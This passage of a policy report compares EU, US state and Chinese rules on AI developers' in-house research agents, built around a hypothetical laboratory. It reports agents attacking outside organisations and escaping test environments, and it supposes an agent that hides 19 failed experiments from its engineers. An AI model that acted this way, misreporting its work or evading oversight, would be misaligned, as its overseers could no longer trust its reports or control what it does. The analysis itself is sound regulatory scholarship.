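The commitment could still help indirectly. An executive who has to answer for the agent has a reason to ask which experiments staff can explain, and the chief risk officer can ask the same question without worrying about the research schedule. The code also treats staff's ability to challenge decisions about systemic risk as a sign of a healthy risk culture. On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published a study of how to interpret the commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The study gives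 a detailed checklist for allocating the four roles, the part it finds most in need of clarification.

### Explaining an incident

Commitment 9 comes nearest to requiring someone to understand what an AI did, but only after something has gone wrong. The time a signatory has for its first report depends on the harm, and runs from when it learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
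- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying itself out of secure storage
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights

The first report must describe the chain of events. Later reports add an analysis of the root cause, covering which of the model's outputs led to the incident, what inputs it had received and which safeguards failed. The final report is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. A company couldn't write a good report without working out what the agent had done. But companies report only to the best of their knowledge and may note that they don't yet have some of the information.

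The code requires this work only for serious incidents, and a poor research decision may never lead to one. Dropping the medical threads would matter under Commitment 9 only if the successor later harmed someone. Investigators would have to trace the harm back to one change among thousands, perhaps a year after an engineer approved it. The code partly addresses this difficulty by expecting companies to keep records in advance, because they may lose or overwrite relevant information before they notice an incident. A record of every run the agent made would help investigators trace the harm, but a record of who clicked "approve" would not.

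### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until a year later. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, require corrective measures and restrict a model's availability in the EU. Under the Act's standard maximum fine, a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could owe 3% of it, or €600 million.

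The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out much of how the evaluation power works in practice. The Commission can request the same access to a model as the provider's employees have, including access to its source code and its weights, the numerical values set during training. It can also require the provider to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators were doing. It may appoint independent experts, after considering any contracts they have had with the provider in at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases it can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. A provider that receives preliminary findings gets at least 21 days to respond. The Commission normally has five years from a breach to impose a fine, but each request for information restarts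 that period, up to a limit of ten years.

With this access, an expert could give the laboratory's agent 20 useless variants of the training data and see whether it reported only the one that looked successful by chance. This would help the AI Office understand the agent, but the laboratory's engineers, who may never have tried such a test, would have no duty to run it or learn the result.

The AI Office has few people for such work. A Commission official told Soares in July that the office had 145 staff, 38 of them in the AI safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

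Its first formal step was to send the August requests for information. One set, about safety and security, went to recipients the Commission did not name publicly, according to Mondaq, and a second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, five days earlier than Mondaq does. He writes that providers with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints, including one for whistleblowers.

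In October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the companies had voluntarily described their agents' attacks on outside organisations, but that the office judged these accounts insufficient. Virkkunen added that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Article 55 contains no such rule. The closest duty in the code is to assess the risk of loss of control and keep it acceptable.

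Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers incidents during testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that view, a company might have to report an escape even though it had not been required to carry out the assessments that could have prevented it.

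The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. One reason she gave was that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A company that doesn't know about an incident can't report it on time, even if its framework is carefully written. She described formal investigations as a possible next step.

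## What California, New York and Illinois require about internal use

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois mention internal use directly, so their coverage is less open to dispute than that of the EU's rules. Whether the EU's rules cover the example laboratory's agent depends on how a court reads general terms from product law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US research institute, explains California's clause on internal use as a recognition that a model can create risks even if only the company's employees use it.

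The three laws share most of their wording. California's SB 53 came first and has applied since 1 January 2026. New York lawmakers then amended their RAISE Act to bring it closer to SB 53 and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026. It goes further than the other two by requiring an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

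### The duties and their deadlines

Each law requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Californian text, lists ten topics that the framework must cover, two of which concern internal use. One is how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models in-house, including the risk that a model circumvents "oversight mechanisms". The other is the review before the company releases a model or uses it "extensively" in-house. Neither California nor Illinois defines "extensively".

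New York copied California's ten topics but requires the company to describe "in detail" how it handles them. A framework with one vague paragraph on internal use might therefore comply with California's law but violate New York's.

The company must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. On its own, that wording would let a company that made no assessments send nothing. The framework requirement partly prevents this, because a company must describe how it assesses the risk and then do what it described. But the company decides how often to assess the risk. If it committed to one assessment a year in its framework, three of the four quarterly summaries might contain nothing new.

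The public won't see these summaries. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, late amendments to SB 53 moved the internal-use assessments from public disclosure to confidential reports. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents, and the states' reporting forms must record whether an incident involved internal use. The table compares the three laws, based on California's text, the New York State Senate's amended bill and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

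| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework covering internal use | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state office accepts | Every three months from 1 January 2027, or on another schedule that the state agency accepts |
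| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines, or has facts for a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the company has facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
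| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not in SB 53 | None | Every year from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
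| First public summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

Illinois has also copied New York's rule that a large developer must file a statement identifying itself. Either state can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file.

These penalties are small for the companies concerned. A developer counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a single $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue. The maximum under the EU AI Act is at least 3%. Fines for several violations could add up, but a public lawsuit would probably worry a company more than the money.

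Illinois's duties start on different dates, so throughout 2027 the state will receive internal-use summaries from companies that don't yet owe it a framework. If a company has no framework for another state either, Illinois law won't determine what its assessments have to cover that year.

### Why the duties concern catastrophe

Every duty about internal use depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which the three laws define in almost identical words. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

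- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user

None of the three statutes has a rule on what staff must understand about a model or its work. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute think tank, describes the laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

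Suppose the engineer accepted the agent's proposal to drop the forum threads about medical symptoms, and this made the next model so poor at medicine that its advice injured more than 50 people. That would still not be a catastrophic risk under the definition, because bad medical advice is not a weapon, a crime or an escape from control. It also doesn't matter under any of the three laws that the engineer failed to see what the model would lose.

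A different proposal might fall within the definition. Suppose the agent proposed dropping documents in which AI systems report their own mistakes, and the next model became more likely to conceal what it was doing. That could raise the risk of a model evading control, so the laboratory would have to deal with it as its framework described. The laboratory could use an automated test for concealment and stop the change if the model failed, and nobody would have to understand why dropping the documents had raised the scores.

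The definition mentions human oversight once, which gives companies some reason to make that oversight real. If an agent attacked another company's computers after an engineer had approved its plan without understanding it, the laboratory might argue that a human had supervised the attack and that the risk was therefore not catastrophic. The state could reply that such an approval wasn't "meaningful" oversight. But this dispute would matter only for a risk of harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and the definition classifies risks without setting a standard that the engineer has to meet.

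### How a framework could require understanding

The rule that a company must follow its own framework is the most direct source of a duty to understand. If the example laboratory's framework said that no large training run would start until an engineer could explain each experiment behind it, that promise would be binding. Starting a run without those explanations could cost the company $1 million in California.

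No law requires the company to make such a promise, though, and the rule gives it a reason not to, because it is easier to break the law by breaching a specific commitment than by breaching one to "appropriate human review." The company could also withdraw the promise. It would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change, so the public might not learn of the change until after the training run had begun.

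The thresholds that Pistillo quoted from the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google measure a model's ability or the pace of the work, which suggests that developers have focused on those. None sets a level of understanding that staff must keep.

The clause on circumventing oversight offers a better legal basis. The six engineers are one of the laboratory's oversight mechanisms, and an agent that reported one lucky experiment and hid 19 failures would circumvent them without breaking into anything. A careful framework would therefore explain how the laboratory checks that the agent's summaries are complete, and might also explain how it tests whether the engineers notice incomplete ones. However, the laboratory could instead describe an automated monitor that blocks suspicious actions and say little about the engineers. The clause also covers only catastrophic risks, and most misleading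 summaries would create none.

A company can also create a duty through what it says, because all three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk or follows its framework. If the laboratory announced that its engineers fully understood every change the agent made to its safety systems, and its managers knew this was untrue, the Attorney General could sue. The laws exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, and a company that says nothing about whether its engineers understand the agent's changes runs no risk under this rule.

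New York's state office can write regulations to implement the RAISE Act and may consider extra reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It could use this power to ask developers to sample their AI-run experiments and report how many their staff can explain. A developer would probably object that this goes beyond catastrophic risk, and even if that objection failed, the company would only have to report the number. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power.

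### Audits in Illinois and California

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify that companies follow their frameworks, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, makes the same complaint with a comparison to Walmart. The public trusts Walmart's accounts because auditors check them, and would have much less reason to trust them if the law only required Walmart to publish them.

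Illinois is the only one of the three states whose frontier law addresses this complaint. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the California and New York laws have no similar audit requirement. From 2028, Illinois will require a large developer to hire an auditor that has no financial interest in it, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. It must also have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published.

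The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the part of the act that contains the framework duty. Compliance includes following the framework, so the auditor would check any promise in it about internal use. The audit doesn't cover the incident-reporting rules, which are in a different part of the act.

The auditor must also write a "detailed assessment" of the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out its commitments. This assessment could reveal that engineers don't understand the changes they approve, even if the company never promised that they would. For example, if the company's framework relies on engineers' approvals to catch dangerous changes, an auditor who assessed that control properly could pick 20 approved experiments, ask the engineers to explain them, and report that they could explain only eight.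 The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would suit this work, though they are untested.

However, the auditor could instead check only that each change has an approval on record. The comparison with Walmart is weakest here, because accountants have detailed rules on what counts as revenue but there is no accepted measure of whether an engineer understood an experiment. The act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, which the profession would have to develop for this subject.

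Secrecy also limits the audit. The company may stop the auditor from copying documents or taking notes. It publishes the report with redactions and must show it to the state on request, also subject to redactions. Another clause keeps unredacted audit reports out of public records when the state holds them, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which suggests that these limits could matter a great deal.

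California state senator Scott Wiener left third-party audits out of SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, which included them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In February 2026, Wiener predicted that the audits might return under the next governor.

In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). SB 813 will allow independent auditors to check whether an AI model or system complies with California law. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

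Whether these laws apply to internal use probably depends on SB 53. SB 53 is a state law that covers internal use, so an audit of compliance with state law could include a company's commitments about its own research agents. The headline on the CBS story refers to laws "requiring" audits, but the story itself describes a framework for audits and rules for auditors, and mentions no duty for developers to commission an audit. If that description is right, the example laboratory could ignore both laws until it chose to hire an auditor, whereas Illinois would fine it for not having one.

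### California's first year

SB 53 is the only one of the three laws with a track record, and most of it is confidential. In February, Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for general counsel, reported that the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system, so companies had to report through the contact details on its website.

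The fullest assessment so far is *Trust but Verify*, a report published on 10 November that Ziosi (2026) wrote for the Carnegie Endowment with a group led by Scott Singer. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a way of producing evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims. Two members of the group have since moved to organisations that the law affects, Michael Chen to the Office of Emergency Services and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to Anthropic.

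Ziosi and her co-authors call the law a critical first step. They say California still has to improve its ability to evaluate models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and respond to recursive self-improvement, which they define as AI fully automating AI research. That definition would exclude the example laboratory, where six people still approve the changes. Ziosi and her co-authors also say the state has yet to settle how detailed a framework must be. The answer will largely determine how much the public learns about internal use.

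By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This review is unlikely to clarify how the law applies to internal use, because it does not have to cover the definition of "deploy", and the statute does not define "extensively".

### Would the 2026 incidents count?

The attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents on outside organisations in 2026 were the first serious test of state reporting laws. It is doubtful whether SB 53 required either company to report them.

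The law counts only four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. Two of them require a death or bodily injury. One covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, and the other covers a developer losing control of a model. A break-in that hurts nobody therefore doesn't meet either definition.

Another kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A regulator could argue that it should be enough that a model evaded its developer's control and caused some harm. But a risk is catastrophic only if the possible harm exceeds 50 casualties or $1 billion, and a company would reply that a break-in with much smaller losses doesn't show that such a risk has materialised.

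The remaining kind requires no injury or loss. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A company testing its agents' hacking skills could not easily rely on that exclusion, because a hacking test is not necessarily designed to elicit deception of the company. However, an agent can leave a test environment through a gap in the environment's defences without deceiving anyone. The company would also be the first to judge whether the catastrophic risk had increased.

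A developer's agent could break into another company's systems without creating a duty to report under SB 53. This is partly because late amendments narrowed some of the incident categories to actual harm, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The EU's code of practice is clearer because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable in their own right.

The public can't look up whether OpenAI or Anthropic reported the attacks to California, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will start publishing annual summaries in 2027, but Johnson (2025), a reporter at the news site CalMatters, notes that these will be anonymous and won't reveal which models were involved. Members of the public can also report incidents under the law, so the victim of a break-in could send its own account, but the Office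 is only required to review reports from developers.

Enforcement would more likely start from a company's framework than from the incident. If the company promised in its framework to keep agents under test away from outside systems, and had not taken the steps it described, the Attorney General could seek a penalty even though the incident wasn't reportable. The case would depend on how specific the promise was.

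California's reporting deadline depends on when a company discovers an incident. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. If that had counted as a critical safety incident, its report would have been due by 4 August. SB 53 doesn't define "discover", and Mondaq's guide advises companies to define it themselves. A company that rarely reads its agents' records will discover incidents later and so get a later deadline. In New York and Illinois, the period starts once the company has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. This makes it harder to delay by avoiding a conclusion, but the facts still have to reach someone who can recognise their importance.

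### The example laboratory in three states

The laboratory has an office in San Francisco and meets the computing and revenue thresholds, so California's duties already apply. Its framework must cover the agent. The agent proposes 400 changes a week, so the laboratory would be unwise to claim that it doesn't use the model extensively. The quarterly summary need not describe any of the roughly 5,200 changes the agent proposes each quarter.

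New York's law is less certain to apply, even though the laboratory has an office there. The RAISE Act covers only frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. If engineers in New York use the agent, the Act covers it from January 2027. If the agent is developed and used only in San Francisco, the Act would not cover it, even if the New York office sold a new model that the agent helped to build. The laboratory could avoid the Act's duties by ending its New York staff's access to the agent, much as it could weaken the case that EU law applies by ending access in Dublin.

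The laboratory has no office in Illinois, but its duties there might be broader. Only the registration rule mentions developing or operating a model in the state. The framework and audit rules apply to a large frontier developer's "frontier models", with no such limit. A court would probably want some connection with Illinois, and selling the next model to customers in Chicago would create one. The auditor could then examine how the laboratory used its agent in San Francisco.

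The first audit duty begins a year after the act takes effect, by which time the agent will have proposed another 20,800 changes. If the framework requires only that an engineer approve each change, an auditor who finds an approval for every change, including the removal of the medical threads, can report that the laboratory has complied.

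## China's rules and the exemption for in-house development

China's main rules on generative AI explicitly exempt a developer's internal use of AI, which lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois have chosen to regulate. The Chinese rules most likely to cover the example laboratory's agent are part of a separate system of ethics review, which can begin before a company has built anything.

### The public-service trigger

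The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures with six other national bodies in July 2023. The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China (Article 2, first paragraph, in the official Chinese text). The third paragraph exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the mainland public.

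The exemption depends on who receives the service, whereas the EU's research exclusions depend mostly on the purpose of the work. The laboratory's agent would therefore be exempt even though its work is clearly commercial. A Chinese developer that offered its models only to customers abroad would also have no obligations under the Measures, however capable the models were.

The wording is unclear if the laboratory already runs a public chatbot on an older model. A strict reader could say that the exemption covers only organisations that offer no public service at all, which would exclude the laboratory. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) reads it as covering any development or use of generative AI that the company doesn't offer to the public. The agent is probably outside the Measures on either reading, because the first paragraph limits them to services offered to the public.

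### What changed after the April 2023 draft

The draft the regulator published on 11 April 2023 applied to those "developing or using" generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China. Han Kun's comparison of the two texts shows that the final version dropped "developing" and added the exemption. The final version also dropped code from its examples of generative AI output, although "other content" could still include it.

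The change is smaller than it first appears, because the draft also referred to serving the public and so arguably did not cover a model that would never leave the company. The change mattered more to a company developing a model for later release, which could have feared under the draft that its duties started during development.

The published explanations for the change are mostly economic. Han Kun reports that regulators substantially revised the draft after public comments and became more tolerant of immature services. In its view, the exemption greatly reduced the burden on companies developing models and reassured those that wanted to use generative AI internally to work more efficiently. Reuters' *China publishes interim rules on generative AI* linked the narrower scope to the government's wish to support the technology at a time when the economy was recovering slowly and Beijing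 had signalled the end of a long crackdown on technology companies. The consulting firm PwC (2023) notes that regulators also removed the draft's fines and preferred to order corrections first, suspending a service only if the provider refused or the breach was serious.

These arguments are reasonable for an office assistant, but they don't cover a model that writes the training code for its successor, which few people would have had in mind in 2023.

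### Filing and security assessment

The heaviest duties apply to a service offered to the public only if it could shape public opinion or mobilise people, as a chatbot open to everyone normally could. Article 17 requires the provider of such a service to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms with the authorities. Han Kun considers these the central requirements for generative AI products.

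A national standard, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, took effect on 1 November 2025. It describes what a safe service should look like, with chapters on training data, the model and safety measures, and an annex on assessment methods. Companies are not strictly bound by it because it is a recommended standard, but they and the authorities can use it as a common reference. CSET notes that the final version gives more detail than an earlier draft on matters such as keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless their use is permitted. It doubts that the stricter parts are enforceable, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete and how quickly they replace their models.

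An assessment of this kind can reveal much about how a company built its model. An assessor can check where the documents came from, whether the company had the right to use them and whether the model gives prohibited answers. During an inspection, officials can also ask the provider to explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work.

The agent's proposal to drop the forum threads about medical symptoms would be much harder to notice. An assessor checks samples of the training data for harmful or unlawful documents, and the threads would no longer be in that data. The company could describe its data accurately without mentioning that an AI had chosen what to leave out.

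### The laboratory in Beijing

Suppose the example laboratory is a Chinese company with its six engineers in Beijing. The agent starts work on Monday 4 January 2027, and on Monday 5 July the company gives the mainland public access to a chatbot based on the successor.

The Interim Measures impose no duties when the agent starts work on 4 January or during the next 26 weeks. They apply to the chatbot from its launch on 5 July, but the agent itself remains exempt. Article 17 adopts the filing procedure in China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which gives a provider ten working days from the start of a service, so the filing is due by 19 July. The April 2023 draft of the Measures required companies to submit a security assessment before launch. The final text refers only to the relevant state provisions, but a careful company would still finish the assessment before 5 July.

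The laboratory could instead supply the successor to other companies that build chatbots. China's 2023 rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated or altered media, also require technical supporters to file their algorithms if the service they support could influence public opinion. This duty still applies only to the model that reaches the public, so it would not cover the agent that helped build it.

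### Ethics review of the research itself

China's ethics rules apply whether or not a system is offered to the public. The Ministry of Science and Technology set up the general system with its *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), under which institutions review their own projects and outside experts re-examine the riskiest. In 2026 ten government departments issued separate measures for AI, which they adopted on 20 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)*, and announced on 3 April.

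Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial translation of the 2026 measures. Under Article 2, they cover AI research and technological development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. They can therefore apply to research on a model that nobody outside the company will ever use.

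The agent's project would be covered if it may pose one of these risks. A project to set how much medical text the next model learns from could plausibly affect health. But the person in charge of the project has to apply for the review, so in practice she is the first to judge whether it needs one.

She applies to the company's own ethics committee, or to an outside service centre if the company has no suitable committee. The application must describe the project's algorithms, data sources, testing methods and expected products, and include a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five committee members must attend the meeting, with a mix of expertise in areas such as AI, ethics and law. The committee normally has 30 days to decide after accepting the application. If the agent is to start on 4 January 2027, the committee should accept the application by 5 December 2026, seven months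 before the Interim Measures first apply to anything the laboratory does.

Several of the questions the committee must consider apply readily to the agent. The committee must review whether the standards for selecting training data are reasonable, so it could ask about the medical threads. It must also review whether users, here the six engineers, can control and guide the system and intervene in it, whether staff have suitable qualifications, and whether logs allow the company to trace each stage of the work. A demanding committee could require the agent to record all 20 variants of an experiment, including the 19 that failed.

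The measures give a more direct opportunity to question AI-run research before it starts than any other rule examined so far. But the committee reviews a plan, and could approve it because the engineers are well qualified and can reject any change, without asking whether they understand the changes they accept. The measures also call for technical means to make systems more explainable, but set no standard for what anyone must be able to explain.

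In CSET's translation, the 2025 draft of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* required applicants to describe how they cleaned their data and to assess the risks of misuse and abuse. The translated final text contains neither requirement, but it replaces a general call for complete and diverse data with a more specific question about standards for selecting training data. Different people translated the two texts, so small differences in wording may not mean much.

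### How often the committee looks again

The committee reviews a project again after approving it, usually within 12 months. Between reviews, the person in charge must promptly report any change in the ethical risks, but she can report only the changes she can detect from the agent's summaries.

Two or more members can approve minor changes to an approved plan through a simpler review. If each of the agent's proposals counted as a change to the plan, those members would receive 400 a week. The laboratory would then have a strong reason to describe its plan so broadly that almost no proposal changed it. The measures don't define how large a project should be, and a duty to understand each experiment would raise the same problem.

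Riskier projects need a second review by experts whom the local or national authorities organise. The list of such projects has three entries:

- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that involve safety or health risks

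The successor probably belongs under the second entry, because it will power a public chatbot. Its development would then need the second review, which can take another 30 days, and follow-up checks about every six months. Outside experts might learn about the agent through the review, since the laboratory would have to describe how it was building the successor. But they may not see the project at all, because Article 26 allows a company to skip the second review if another procedure, such as the filing for generative AI, already makes compliance with ethical requirements a condition.

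It is less clear whether the list covers the agent itself. The list doesn't mention AI that builds AI, and its entry on settings with safety risks more naturally describes systems such as self-driving cars and medical robots. An official worried about AI escaping control could still argue that an agent with access to training code works in such a setting.

Enforcement is also uncertain. The measures set no fines and instead refer to penalties in other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law. In May 2026 the ministry launched a pilot programme to work out how to carry out the reviews, starting in provinces and cities that already host national AI pilot zones. It is too early to say how closely a committee at a large developer would question its colleagues.

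An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added an article on AI. The article commits the state to support AI research, improve ethical rules and strengthen risk monitoring. Those are tasks for the government, so the article doesn't require a developer to supervise its research agents.

### Self-improving AI in the safety framework

The most explicit Chinese text on AI that improves AI is a guidance document. National Technical Committee 260, China's main cybersecurity standards committee, works under the internet regulator and has published an AI safety framework each year since 2024. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern about loss of control in the second version. The third, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on 14 September.

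The framework's preface says that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress through recursive self-improvement, and it calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed human foresight and control. One of the framework's principles is that AI must always remain under human control, and that principle makes no exception for AI in research. The framework also gives model developers safety responsibilities separate from those of service providers, which could support rules on research before release.

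Some of the risks they describe are similar to those the laboratory faces. They warn that models may deceive evaluators or hide their abilities, and cite reports of a model that broke out of a test environment and entered real systems to improve its score. They warn that careless use of AI-generated training data can make a model lose rare information and amplify earlier errors. A laboratory whose agent both produced and filtered training data would have to consider that risk.

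The framework is not binding, but it can influence binding rules. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a commentary on a South Korean news site, describes a path from the framework to national standards, then to rules for each industry and then to companies' own procedures. It also reports that an appendix on agents calls for limited permissions and human approval of high-risk operations. Starting a large training run might reasonably count as high-risk, but dropping some documents from the training data probably wouldn't.

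A separate government policy on agents from May 2026 comes closer to requiring informed control. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters, reports that developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Under the policy, users should know about the decisions an agent makes on its own and keep the final say. If the policy covered the laboratory's agent, its engineers would have a good claim to be told about the 19 failed runs, because the agent itself decided to leave them out. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, so the company itself would probably check whether the engineers were told.

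Binding rules may follow. According to a weekly digest from a national research centre for industrial cybersecurity, China's standards authority approved work in July 2026 on a mandatory national standard for the safety of agent applications, and the state planning agency promised to speed up work on a general AI law. If either text covers only services for the public, as the Interim Measures do, it will not apply to the laboratory's agent.

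## Whistleblower protection for staff who see the automation

The example laboratory's agent has no outside users or testers, so if the laboratory leaves something out of its reports, probably only its own staff will know. The laboratory does not have to include in its required government reports how many of the 400 weekly changes its engineers actually read. Each of the six engineers knows how many she reads and could guess the number for the others.

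The California Senate Judiciary Committee made a similar argument in its analysis of an early version of SB 53. Its reasons for protecting experts who warn of risks were that the models are opaque and their development is lightly regulated.

### California's two levels of protection

SB 53 added whistleblower protections to California's Labor Code (reproduced on FindLaw). A frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for disclosing information, or use a contract or policy to prevent the disclosure, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53's rules or that a catastrophic risk from its activities poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate.

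A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, finds it unclear whether this means only the safety team or also anyone who works on information security. The text gives the broader reading some support, because in the FindLaw copy of the Labor Code a critical safety incident includes a theft of model weights that causes only a loss of property. The six engineers could argue that approving changes is a way of managing the risk of a model escaping control. Their argument would be much stronger if the company's framework named their approval as a safeguard.

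Other employees have a narrower right under an older section of the Labor Code, which protects anyone who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or a manager. LawAI concludes that this section protects any employee who reports a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, an undisclosed critical incident or a breach of the company's framework, because SB 53's duties are now law. Only covered employees are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law.

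Large developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. Employees need only a good-faith belief to use it. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation, and officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except where a report accuses one of them. However, an employee who reports in good faith but without reasonable cause has no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes her. LawAI notes that the law doesn't explicitly stop companies from trying to identify employees who report. At the example laboratory, a report about careless approvals would most likely have come from one of six people.

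An employee who sues has to show that her report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend that order. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, a hundredth of the maximum for breaking SB 53's other rules, so LawAI expects lawsuits to deter companies more than fines do.

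Protecting whistleblowers doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on their warnings. LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless the company has broken a law. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, argue that SB 53 places far more moral responsibility on employees than legal responsibility on companies.

### Illinois and New York

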